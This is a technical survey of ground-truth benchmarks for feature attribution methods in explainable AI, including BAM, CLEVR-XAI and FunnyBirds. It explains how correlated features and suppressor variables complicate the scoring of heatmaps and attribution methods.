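# Ground-truth benchmarks for feature attribution methods, and the feature correlations they leave out

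## What a ground-truth benchmark is and why correlated features matter

A feature attribution method gives each input feature of a machine learning model a score for its part in the model's output. The features may be the pixels of an image, the columns of a table or the time points of a recording. For images, the scores form a heatmap, and researchers often call the method a saliency method. Feature attribution methods are part of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI). Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) write in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that people hope to use the scores to find faults in models and data, discover new associations in science, and identify what someone would have to change to get a different outcome.

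A ground-truth benchmark tests feature attribution methods on a problem whose answer is known in advance because the benchmark's makers built the data or the model. Some benchmarks generate all their data from scratch, while others use semi-synthetic data, which is real data altered in a known way, for example by inserting an object into a photograph. The ground truth marks features as relevant if they carry information about the target (the quantity to be predicted). The rest, such as background pixels, are irrelevant. How the makers generate the irrelevant features matters a great deal, especially whether they vary independently of the relevant ones.

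### Attribution on a small example

Suppose a bank's model computes a credit score as 3 × income + 1 × savings + 0 × age, where each feature is measured as a difference from the average customer. An applicant with income 1, savings 4 and age 2 gets a score of 7. Income matters most if we measure importance by slope, because one more unit of income adds 3 points, while one more unit of savings adds only 1. Savings matter most if we measure contribution to this applicant's score, because they add 4 points and income adds 3. Age gets zero on both measures. Both rankings are correct, and the common attribution methods differ partly in which one they return.

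- **Gradients** are the derivatives of the output with respect to each feature, here (3, 1, 0).
- **Integrated Gradients** averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input, often all zeros, to the actual input, and multiplies the average by the distance covered, which gives (3, 4, 0).
- **Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** starts from the output of a neural network and passes its value back layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among the inputs that fed it.
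- **LIME** samples variations of the input, fits a simple linear model to the outputs near it and reports that model's coefficients, here close to (3, 1, 0).
- **SHAP** approximates the Shapley value, a feature's average contribution to the output over all orders in which features can be added.

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) points out that the basic rule of LRP reduces to weight times input for a linear model, so it also returns (3, 4, 0).

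The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, write it as

φ_i = (1/M!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)],

where M is the number of features, R runs over all M! orders, S_R is the set of features that come before feature i in that order, and v(S) is the expected output of the model when only the features in S are known. In the credit example, with independent features, this again gives (3, 4, 0). With correlated features the result depends on how one computes v(S), and there are two ways to do it.

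### Why real data supply no answer key

A photograph in a real dataset comes with a label such as "dog", but no record of which pixels a classifier should use, let alone which ones a particular trained network did use. When a heatmap highlights something odd, the attribution method may have failed, or it may have correctly exposed a flaw in the model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that we cannot tell which by looking at the heatmap.

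Having experts mark the right features is an imperfect way to test attributions, because a model may exploit a statistical pattern that no expert knows about. The experts would then reject a correct attribution. Haufe and colleagues raise this objection and add that people also come to believe incorrect explanations.

Researchers have also used the outline of the labelled object as a stand-in for the correct attribution. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, explain that this can mislead on real photographs because classifiers miss a cow that stands on a beach and find a "herd of sheep" in a lush hilly landscape without any sheep. An attribution that highlights the hillside is accurate for such a classifier but would score badly against an outline. A rule that always points at the centre of the image, however, can score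 well because it often hits the object.

A third approach is to delete the features with the highest scores and measure how far the model's performance falls, which researchers call a test of faithfulness. But a deleted pixel has to be replaced with something, and the altered image may be unlike anything in the training data. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) say this is why model-based ground truth is hard to obtain with real data. They also cite a review that found more than 400 evaluation metrics in 41 families, which they take as a sign that the field has not agreed on what a good explanation is.

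### Two kinds of ground truth

Researchers who build the test problem themselves don't have to guess the correct answer, but they still have to decide what that answer describes. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) distinguishes between ground truth that researchers extract from synthetic data and ground truth that they extract from interpretable models. A similar distinction matters most for correlated features.

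Data-based ground truth depends on how the data were generated, not on what the trained model does with them. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) allow a feature X to count as important only if X and the target Y are statistically dependent. Under this definition, an attribution method must not credit a feature that is independent of the target, but it need not credit every feature that is associated with the target, because a model may not need them all.

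Model-based ground truth is determined by what the model computes, regardless of the statistics of the data. For a linear model, researchers commonly use the coefficients as ground truth, a practice that *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) describes and criticises. Several standard measures of agreement with the coefficients depend only on their order and signs, so an explanation scores the same on these measures whether the coefficients are 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.9 and 0.1. For a neural network, one can remove part of the input and record the change in output, g = f(x) − f(x without the part), provided the altered input still looks natural. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use this second approach and say that most evaluation frameworks do too.

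An answer key based on the model may not be unique. Take a model that outputs 1 if either of two switches is on, and an input with both on. With both switches off as the baseline, each switch has a Shapley value of one half. A method that looks for the smallest set of features sufficient for the output returns only one switch, and either is correct. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) makes the general point that Shapley methods and methods based on minimal sufficient subsets aim at different ground truths.

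The two notions part company when a model ignores an informative feature. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality for 25,535 people in the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey. The model had age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference as inputs, and they deliberately left out body mass index (BMI). They then computed Shapley values in two versions:

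- The *interventional* version breaks the dependence between the known features and the rest when it computes v(S). It gave BMI zero.
- The *observational* version fills in the unknown features with values that are plausible given the known ones. It gave BMI some of the credit, because BMI is correlated with features that the model does use.

Chen and colleagues call the interventional version "true to the model" and the observational version "true to the data", and argue that the choice between them should depend on the purpose. On loan data, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. In a second test, they used real expression data for 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes' expression levels plus noise. The observational ranking recovered more of the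 40 genes. Their sparse model tended to pick one gene from a correlated group, and the observational version spread the credit over the others.

Chen and colleagues and *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) both state that the two versions return the same numbers when features are uncorrelated. A benchmark with independent features therefore cannot distinguish between them. When features are correlated, the interventional version also has to evaluate the model on combinations of values that rarely occur in the training data, so correlation also causes difficulty for people who only want to describe the model.

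### Scores for comparing an attribution with the ground truth

Four scores recur in the benchmarks. Before computing them, researchers usually take the absolute value of each attribution so that strongly negative attributions also count as important.

*Precision among the top k features* is the share of the k highest-scored features that are relevant, where k is usually the number of relevant features. *Relevance mass accuracy*, which Arras and colleagues introduced, is the sum of the scores on relevant features divided by the sum of all scores. Subtracting it from 1 gives the false-positive attribution, the share of the total score on features that the ground truth marks as irrelevant.

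Consider an image of four pixels in a row, A, B, C and D, of which A and B are relevant. Two methods return these attributions:

| | A (relevant) | B (relevant) | C | D | Precision, top 2 | Relevance mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Method 2 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

For both methods the two highest scores fall on A and C, so one of the top two is relevant and precision is 1/2. The mass accuracy of method 1 is (0.60 + 0.05)/1.00 = 0.65, and that of method 2 is 0.97. If the model uses only pixel A, method 2's attribution is nearly correct, but its precision is still 1/2 because B is not in the top two. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, prefer mass accuracy because it does not penalize a correct attribution when the model uses only some of the relevant pixels. Mass accuracy has to be compared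 with a chance level, though, which depends on how much of the image is relevant. An attribution spread evenly over the image scores 0.5 here, but would score only 0.05 if the relevant object filled a twentieth of the image.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant feature has a higher score than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. (Researchers use the same quantity to measure how well a classifier separates two classes, so a paper may report one AUROC for its model and another for its attributions.)

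The *earth mover's distance* is the least work needed to move the attribution onto the relevant pixels, where work is the amount moved times the distance. For method 1, where half the attribution must end up at A and half at B, it is 0.55 pixel-widths. Clark and colleagues divide this by the largest distance between any two pixels, here 3, and subtract the result from 1, which gives about 0.82. Unlike the other scores, this one penalizes importance placed close to a relevant pixel less than importance placed in the far corner.

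### A feature that improves prediction without carrying information

Models can also rely on a feature that contains no information about the target. The standard example has two features. Let y be the target and d some disturbance independent of it, and let

x1 = y + d and x2 = d.

Wilming and colleagues take this example from work that Haufe and others published in 2014, and Kindermans and colleagues use a close relative of it. To make it concrete, let y and d each be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Four cases are then equally likely:

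| y | d | x1 | x2 | x1 − x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The model x1 − x2 recovers y without error. x1 alone determines y when it is 2 or −2 but leaves a guess when it is 0, so predictions from x1 alone are correct 75% of the time on average. x2 alone predicts y no better than chance, since x2 = +1 occurs as often with y = +1 as with y = −1. Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable because it is independent of the target but shares noise with a relevant feature, which lets the model subtract that noise. When x1 is 0, for example, knowing x2 as well is enough to determine y.

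The two kinds of ground truth now conflict for x2. It is irrelevant by the data-based definition, but its coefficient in the model is −1, equal in magnitude to x1's.

The gradient is (1, −1) everywhere. In the second row of the table, where x1 is 0 and x2 is −1, weight times input gives 0 to x1 and 1 to x2, so the suppressor receives all the credit for a correct prediction. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and the interventional Shapley value return the same pair. The observational Shapley value gives each feature ½, because knowing either one alone leaves the expected output at 0 and adding the other raises it to 1. In the first row, where x1 = 2 already determines the output, the same calculation gives x2 zero. A method that is "true to the data" in the sense of Chen and colleagues can therefore still disagree with a data-based ground truth.

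Haufe and colleagues list all five methods introduced above as able to assign importance to suppressors, though for Shapley values this may depend on the choice of v(S). The activation pattern, a method that relates the model's output to each feature separately, assigns x2 zero importance.

A deletion test would not flag any of this as an error, because removing x2 lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%, which makes a method that credits x2 look faithful. Whether such credit is a mistake is disputed, partly because the phrase "the model uses this feature" is ambiguous here. Haufe and colleagues observe that changing x2 in the input while leaving x1 alone changes the output, but changing the disturbance d at its source moves x1 and x2 together and leaves the output unchanged.

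The noise in two real features is usually only partly correlated. Wilming and colleagues cover this case with normally distributed noise that has standard deviation s1 in the first feature, x1, and s2 in the second, x2, with correlation c between the two. The best linear classifier then gives the suppressor x2 a weight of −c·s1/s2 times the weight of x1. With the variances they use for illustration, 0.8 and 0.5, x2 has the larger weight in absolute value once c exceeds about 0.79. When c = 0, the weight of x2 is zero, so the gradient gives this irrelevant feature no attribution.

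### Three sources of correlation

A feature can be correlated with a relevant one because both contain the target's signal, as with two patches of fur on the same dog. A simple model of this is x1 = y + n1 and x2 = y + n2, where y is the target and n1 and n2 are separate noise terms. Each feature predicts the target by itself, and a model can average out some of the noise by combining them. Both are relevant under a data-based definition, even if the trained model uses only one.

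A feature can also be associated with the target through confounding, which Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) define in *Feature salience* as an unobserved variable that influences both an input feature and the target. They give the example of a well-known classifier of horses and cars, trained on images in which a photographer's watermark was more common in one class than in the other. The watermark has nothing to do with horses as animals, but in those images it predicts the label and is therefore correlated with the pixels of the horse. Such a confounded feature meets the condition for importance under the definition of Wilming and colleagues. That doesn't mean a model should rely on it, since the association may disappear in new data, which would make the model less accurate.

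Shared noise can make a feature useful to a model even when that feature alone carries no information about the class. Suppose the same watermark appears equally often in both classes and covers part of the animal. The watermark alone doesn't help predict the class, but a good model can use the visible watermark to work out what lies beneath it. In a medical example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease depends on blood pressure and is unrelated to age, but baseline blood pressure changes with age. A model given the patient's age can correct for the baseline, which improves the diagnosis. A doctor who sees age highlighted may then wrongly conclude that the disease depends on it.

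Of the three, only shared noise leaves the correlated feature irrelevant under a data-based definition. If x1 is the sum of signal and noise, x1 = y + n, and x2 is independent of y, then cov(x1, x2) = cov(y, x2) + cov(n, x2) = cov(n, x2), so any covariance between the two features must come from the noise. A data-based benchmark of this additive kind therefore contains at least potential suppressors if its relevant and irrelevant features are correlated, and it leaves out linear suppression if they are not.

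### The charge against existing benchmarks

Clark and colleagues argue in *XAI-TRIS* that most published benchmarks are built to exclude realistic correlations between features that depend on the class, such as the object in the foreground, and features that do not, such as the background.

In their lighting example, parts of a photograph's background reveal how bright the scene was, and a model can use them to correct for the lighting on the object and so recognise it better. This has the same structure as the two-feature example. The brightness of an object pixel depends on both the object's surface and the light falling on it, while the brightness of a plain wall depends mainly on the light. The wall is the same for every class and therefore irrelevant, but the model can use it to estimate the light's contribution and subtract that from the brightness of the object pixel. Light multiplies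 the reflectance of a surface, so the subtraction applies to the logarithms of brightness.

If the criticism is right, high scores on such a benchmark are weak evidence of how a method behaves on photographs. When the background noise is independent, the best linear model puts no weight on the background, so a method that just reports the weights looks flawless. When the noise is correlated, the same method highlights background pixels. This is not an error under a model-based answer key, provided the model relies on those pixels. But many users assume that a highlighted feature is related to the target, and for them these pixels are false positives.

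It is harder to say how often suppressors matter in practice. Haufe and colleagues argue from examples like age and blood pressure that they are common in real datasets. The criticism of the benchmarks is also broad. The introduction to *XAI-TRIS* cites six studies from 2020 to 2022 as the recent work with ground-truth data, and applies its criticism to "most" of them without discussing each one. One of the six is CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark by Arras and colleagues made of computer-rendered scenes of geometric solids on a grey surface. Arras and colleagues used the same uniform surface in every image so that the background would hold no information. But the lighting direction varies between scenes, and a model may still be able to infer it from the surface.

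## Images composed from parts: BAM, CLEVR-XAI and FunnyBirds

Someone who assembles an image from separate parts knows which pixels belong to which part. BAM uses images assembled this way from objects cut from photographs, CLEVR-XAI from rendered solids, and FunnyBirds from cartoon birds. The way the parts are assembled also determines whether the background carries information about the object, alone or combined with the object's pixels.

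### BAM: objects pasted into scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) cut objects out of photographs in the MSCOCO collection and pasted them into scenes from the MiniPlaces collection. They used ten kinds of object, such as backpack, bird and dog, and ten kinds of scene, such as bedroom, bamboo forest and corn field. They discarded scenes that already contained any of the ten kinds of object. Each of the 100 pairings has 1,000 images. The object is a third to a half the size of the scene image and is placed at random.

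Every image has two labels, one for its object and one for its scene. Yang and Kim trained one network to predict the object and a second to predict the scene, both on the same images. Without the objects, the accuracy of the object network falls from 91.1% to 9.7%, which is about chance for ten classes, while the accuracy of the scene network rises slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. The pasted dog therefore matters far more to the object network than to the scene network. Yang and Kim don't claim to know how much any pixel matters in absolute terms. Their ground truth is this comparison, and they derive three scores from comparisons of this kind:

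- The *model contrast score* is the average attribution on the object's pixels for the object network minus the same average for the scene network. It should be large.
- The *input dependence rate* concerns the scene network alone. It is the share of images in which the object receives less attribution than the patch of scene it covers receives in the original photograph. Randomly chosen regions give about 50%.
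- The *input independence rate* uses a dog whose pixels Yang and Kim adjusted until the network's output was nearly the same with and without it. In one example the output vector moved by 0.2, compared with its own length of 31.9. The score is the share of images in which adding this dog changes the attribution in its region by less than 10%.

Grad-CAM did well on all three scores. It weights each feature map of a network's last convolutional layer by the map's average gradient, then enlarges the sum to the size of the image. The plain gradient did well on the second and third scores but had a low model contrast score. TCAV had the highest model contrast score, but it measures a network's sensitivity to a human-named concept, such as "dog", and so returns no heatmap. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, gave similar heatmaps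 for different networks, with the edges of the dog always visible.

On the input independence rate, most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient gave the adjusted dog much more attribution than the scene beneath it in over 80% of images. Yang and Kim count these as false positives. They suspect the cause is multiplying by the input, as Integrated Gradients does, because a dog that stands out has pixel values that stand out, whether or not it affects the output. This conclusion is less certain than those from the other two scores, because an unchanged output does not prove that the network ignores the dog. Positive and negative contributions inside the dog can cancel, and since Yang and Kim keep only positive attributions, the positive contributions would still show up in the heatmap.

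In the main dataset, object and scene are independent by construction, with every object equally common in every scene and placed at random. The procedure doesn't relight the object or add a shadow, so a pasted dog keeps the light of its original photograph, and the scene holds no information about that light. The dog hides part of the scene, but its colours carry no information about what lies behind it. Natural correlations remain only within each scene photograph, for instance between a bed and the wall behind it, and BAM's ground truth doesn't divide the scene into relevant and irrelevant pixels.

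Yang and Kim also made ten smaller sets in which object and scene are correlated. A dog appears in every image of some scene classes, from one class in the first set to all ten in the last. When the dog appears only in bamboo forests, it predicts the label. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey that describes BAM, lists this control over the correlation as a feature of the dataset. To check how much the dog mattered, Yang and Kim removed it from test images of bamboo forests:

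| Scene classes with a dog | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the dog (%) | 97 | 98 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 95 | 92 | 93 | 92 | 95 |
| Accuracy without it (%) | 78 | 77 | 81 | 75 | 78 | 81 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |

The loss is 14 to 21 points when up to six classes have the dog, and close to zero when seven or more do. The model contrast scores of TCAV and Grad-CAM followed this drop most closely. The dog is a confounder, like the watermark on the horse pictures, so these datasets do not test how a method handles a suppressor.

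### CLEVR-XAI: a question selects the object

In BAM the same object is the target for one network and a distraction for the other. Arras and colleagues get a similar contrast within a single network by asking it different questions about the same image. They reused the scene generator that Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) introduced in *CLEVR*, a test of visual reasoning. Each scene has 3 to 10 solids, each with a random position, shape (three options), colour (eight), material (two) and size (two).

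The generator represents each question as a short program that gives the true answer when run on the list of objects in the scene. The program also determines the ground-truth mask. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the program narrows the list down to one object and reads off its material, so the mask is the pixels of that sphere. CLEVR-XAI has 39,761 of these simple questions, each about an attribute of one object, on 10,000 images.

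Another 100,000 questions on the same images are complex. They require the network to count, compare or relate objects, so it is less clear which objects are relevant. Arras and colleagues therefore define several masks of increasing size. In one example, the program identifies a small brown sphere and then collects the other objects of the same size. The narrowest mask contains only the sphere. The next adds the other small objects, and a wider one adds everything the program selected at any step, including a large purple cylinder selected only because it is shiny.

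Arras and colleagues tested a Relation Network that they had trained on the original CLEVR data. It has four convolutional layers for the image, a recurrent network for the question, and further layers that compare pairs of image locations using the question. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones correctly, and they scored attributions only for the correct answers.

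They report relevance mass accuracy and a second score, *relevance rank accuracy*, which is precision among the top k features with k set to the size of the mask. A few extreme values outside the mask can ruin the mass accuracy but hardly affect the rank accuracy. The averages for the simple questions are:

| Method | Mass accuracy, target object | Rank accuracy, target object | Mass accuracy, all objects |
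|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
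| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Excitation Backprop is LRP with one particular rule in every layer. SmoothGrad takes the mean of the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance. Deconvnet is related to Guided Backpropagation, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Guided Backpropagation by Grad-CAM.

The target covers 428 of the image's 16,384 pixels on average, so an attribution spread evenly over the image would have a mass accuracy of about 0.03. If the ground truth includes all objects, that baseline rises to about 0.16. Even Grad-CAM scores higher than an evenly spread attribution.

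These are best-case results, because Arras and colleagues tried several variants of each method and ten ways of combining the three colour channels into one score, and report whichever did best on the simple questions. For mass accuracy, the best way of combining channels generally squared the values, which favours heatmaps with sharp peaks. If a target pixel scores 0.9 and a background pixel 0.3, the target's share is 0.75 before squaring and 0.90 after. They kept the same settings for the complex questions, and the order of the methods changed little. With the narrowest mask, LRP had a mass accuracy of 0.82 and Integrated Gradients 0.67.

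The scores also depend on the network's confidence. LRP's mass accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.90 when only answers with a predicted probability above 0.99999 are counted. Arras and colleagues suggest that a less confident network may rely on several objects, in which case an attribution that scores below 1 may be accurate.

### What the grey surface does to the scores

CLEVR-XAI randomizes the objects' attributes and positions and uses the same grey floor in every scene, so objects can't be correlated with backgrounds the way cows are with meadows. But Arras and colleagues rendered the objects and floor together under the same lights, which makes their appearance interdependent in ways that BAM's pasting doesn't.

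The CLEVR-XAI masks exclude shadows, although the outline of an object's shadow depends on the object's shape. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that a network could use shadows to answer questions about shape. If it did, the benchmark would count a correct attribution to the shadow as an error. The shadow would be a relevant feature wrongly marked as irrelevant, not a suppressor, because it carries information about the answer.

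The floor outside the shadows is a better candidate for a suppressor, because it shares the sphere's light but not its material. Nobody has measured how much the trained network uses the floor this way. LRP puts only 4% of its attribution outside the objects, which suggests that the network relies little on the floor.

The 3% for Integrated Gradients is much weaker evidence. The baseline chosen by tuning was the average colour of the training images, which is close to the grey of the floor, so most background pixels barely differ from it. The method multiplies by that difference, so it assigns these pixels almost no relevance even if the network uses the floor. With the usual black baseline, its mass accuracy falls from 0.71 to 0.27. Arras and colleagues make the same point about Gradient × Input, which they expect would have done better with pixel values shifted to an average of zero. No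 single baseline colour could match the background of a photograph this closely, so the plain floor probably explains part of the high rank of Integrated Gradients.

Objects also partly hide each other. Arras and colleagues wanted this because a network could otherwise recognise a shape from the empty space around it. As a result, an irrelevant object sometimes hides part of the target, and a network may need that object's pixels to tell a half-hidden sphere from some other shape.

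### FunnyBirds: removing parts and rendering again

A mask marks where the answer can be found but does not rank the pixels or objects inside it. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) obtains a ranking by removing one part at a time and measuring the effect on the network. Each bird has five parts, chosen from 4 beaks, 3 eyes, 6 wings, 4 feet and 9 tails. These give 2,592 possible combinations, and the paper uses 50 of them, drawn at random, as species. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, and a human expert classified 97.4% of the test images correctly.

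Hesse and colleagues measured how much the beak matters to a network by rendering the same scene without the beak and recording how far the network's score for the correct species fell. This drop gives a model-based ground truth for a part that people can name. So that the network would be familiar with such images, they also trained it on incomplete birds, removing a random number of parts, from none to all five, from half of the training images. A bird without a beak may fit several species, so they counted as correct every species that has all the remaining parts.

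They then compare each explanation with these measurements on three properties, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- *Completeness* measures whether the parts that the explanation marks as important are enough for the network to keep its prediction, whether removing them changes the prediction, and whether the explanation leaves out parts and background objects that don't matter.
- *Correctness* compares the explanation's ranking of the five parts with the ranking by measured drop. It is ½ + ρ/2, where ρ is the rank correlation, so an unrelated ranking scores 0.5 and a reversed one scores 0. A method that only swaps the top two parts has ρ = 0.9 and scores 0.95.
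- *Contrastivity* uses two other species that each share two different parts with the bird in the image. An explanation for one of them should highlight the parts which that species shares.

The study covers 24 combinations of network and method. Four methods that work with any of the three standard networks had these average scores, with correctness in brackets:

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
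|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 (0.67) | 0.81 (0.59) | 0.82 (0.65) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 (0.75) | 0.69 (0.55) | 0.66 (0.70) |
| RISE | 0.78 (0.73) | 0.62 (0.56) | 0.77 (0.79) |
| Input × Gradient | 0.69 (0.55) | 0.64 (0.54) | 0.57 (0.51) |

RISE covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes. BagNet had the highest average, 0.90. This network scores small patches of the image separately and adds up the results, so a heatmap describes it almost exactly. A version of LRP for vision transformers had 0.86, and ProtoPNet, which explains a prediction by pointing to similar patches in training images, had only 0.48. LIME has about 0.3 because Hesse and colleagues used it to mark pixels only as important or not, which gives it zero for correctness and contrastivity. Its completeness is between 0.86 and 0.91, similar to that of Integrated Gradients.

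Every method is weak on correctness. The best score, 0.79, corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.58. Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 scores 0.59, which corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.18. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods may fail to rank the parts, or that a heatmap may be too simple a description of the network.

The second explanation is worth taking seriously because the parts are redundant. With 50 species drawn from 2,592 combinations, the chance that another species shares a given bird's beak, eyes, wings and feet is only about one in seven, and a match on any other four parts is less likely. Four parts therefore usually identify the bird, and removing the fifth may change the network's output little even if the network normally uses it. As with the two switches, more than one answer key is then defensible. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measurement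 treats the network as if it processed each part separately, which real networks need not do.

### Light and background in FunnyBirds

Hesse and colleagues add background objects at random and vary the light and the viewpoint. They checked that networks classify images with all five parts removed no better than chance. This shows that the background by itself contains no information about the species, but the check would not detect a suppressor.

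Another of their measurements comes closer to testing for suppressors. They remove one background object at a time, leaving the whole bird in place, and count how often the score for the correct species falls by less than 5%. This happens at least 99% of the time for six of the seven networks, and 87% of the time for the B-cos network, whose design forces weights to align with the input. If the networks relied heavily on background objects to judge the light, these removals should have lowered the score more often.

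The bird's body could still act as a suppressor. Like the plain wall in the lighting example, it is the same for every class and is lit by the same light as the relevant parts. Hesse and colleagues never remove the body, so none of the published measurements would show whether a network uses it as a suppressor. Shadows cause a smaller mismatch. Rendering the scene without a wing also removes any shadow the wing cast, so the measured drop includes the shadow's effect, but only attribution on the wing and a narrow margin around it counts toward the explanation's score.

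Hesse and colleagues also tried using real photographs as backgrounds and adding textures to the parts, but left both out of the final dataset because the networks learned to ignore them and the results hardly changed. This is expected when the background varies independently of the object, so the trial doesn't show that the results would hold for a bird photographed in its natural surroundings.

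### Why the benchmarks rank Grad-CAM so differently

Grad-CAM is among the best methods on BAM and the worst on CLEVR-XAI. On FunnyBirds it ties for second place when applied to VGG16 and is mediocre on the other networks. Object size probably explains much of this. The last convolutional layer of the Relation Network has a grid of only 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers about 330 pixels, while the average small target in CLEVR-XAI covers 189. Grad-CAM can't fit its attribution inside such an object. For targets of more than 1,000 pixels, its rank accuracy rises from 0.17 to 0.55, while LRP's stays almost the same. BAM's objects are far larger relative to the image, and BAM compares average attributions between networks or images, so even a blurred heatmap can give the right result.

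Grad-CAM has the lowest mass accuracy of all methods even for the large targets, at 0.29, so size doesn't fully explain its poor result. Arras and colleagues attribute it to Grad-CAM averaging gradients over the image, which dilutes the information about location.

Guided Backpropagation, by contrast, did poorly on BAM because its heatmaps changed little between networks. It had also failed an earlier test by Adebayo and others, who randomised a network's weights and checked whether the heatmap changed. On CLEVR-XAI, however, it is in the upper half for rank accuracy, and its heatmap depends on the question rather than simply outlining every object. The target receives 0.58 of the attribution and all objects together receive 0.72, so the target gets about 80% of the attribution on objects while making up about 16% of their area.

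### The design in 2026: shapes on "Where's Waldo?" scenes

Benchmark makers still choose backgrounds that are independent of the object. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) draws a circle, square or triangle, either filled or empty, on a crowded picture from the "Where's Waldo?" books. The network has to identify which of the six shapes is present. Colour, rotation, size and position are random, and some shapes are very small, which makes them hard for coarse methods such as Grad-CAM to locate. The ground truth is the mask of the shape.

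All six classes have the same distribution of backgrounds, and the training and test images use different pictures. Domeniconi and colleagues wanted this because in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, some species of bird may appear only in front of trees. A network can then use the trees to identify the bird, so the bird's outline is no longer a valid ground truth. They argue that when backgrounds predict nothing, including the background in an attribution is "definitely an error". Their networks reach about 99% accuracy on the test images, which they take as a sign that the networks classify by shape.

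The argument rules out confounding, and because they overlay the shape without matching it to the scene's light, it also rules out shared lighting. It does not fully establish that every background pixel is irrelevant to the network. To recognise a filled triangle on a crowded page, a network has to find where the triangle's colour stops, which means comparing pixels just inside the edge with pixels just outside. A network may also use only part of the shape, a problem that other benchmark makers have tried to solve directly. In that case, the score used for the overlaid shapes, cosine similarity between heatmap and mask, penalises an accurate heatmap. If the network relies equally on a quarter of the shape's pixels and the heatmap shows exactly these, its relevance mass accuracy is 1 but its cosine similarity is 0.5.

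Domeniconi and colleagues use the dataset to test the measures that researchers rely on for real photographs, which have no ground truth. One such measure, Average Drop, is the fall in the network's confidence when the image is multiplied by the heatmap. A heatmap that marks every pixel as fully important gets the best possible score. Domeniconi and colleagues ran ten attribution methods on four networks and calculated how well each measure correlates with cosine similarity on the shapes and with the overall score on FunnyBirds. Average Drop had the lowest correlation on both. Their own measure, ARCC, which combines a deletion test with checks on how compact and how stable the heatmap is, had the highest correlation on the shapes. On FunnyBirds, ARCC and the deletion test alone did about equally well.

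They then used ARCC to compare methods on ImageNet photographs, so the limits of the synthetic backgrounds affect that comparison too. Crediting a suppressor raises a method's score on a deletion test but lowers its score against a mask of the object. This conflict doesn't arise in images where the background is independent of the object, so a high correlation there doesn't show that the two measures would agree on photographs. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset lacks the variety of natural scenes, and they plan to add more complex backgrounds and occlusion.

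## Making sure the model uses the marked feature: relabelled photographs and hand-built networks

A trained network can classify accurately without using all the features that a benchmark marks as relevant. For example, it can distinguish squares from circles by their corners alone.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, produced such a case with a training set of only two images. One has a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge. The other has a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The trained network classified both images correctly. Zhang and colleagues then tested it on the edge objects and the central objects separately. It classified both edge images correctly but only one of the two central images, so it must have given both central images the same label. They conclude that the network ignores the centre, which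 a mask of the objects would mark as relevant. An image with half its content missing is unlike the training data, and no benchmark trains on two images, so the example shows only that a network can ignore a marked object. The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for the general phenomenon that many models can be equally accurate while using different information.

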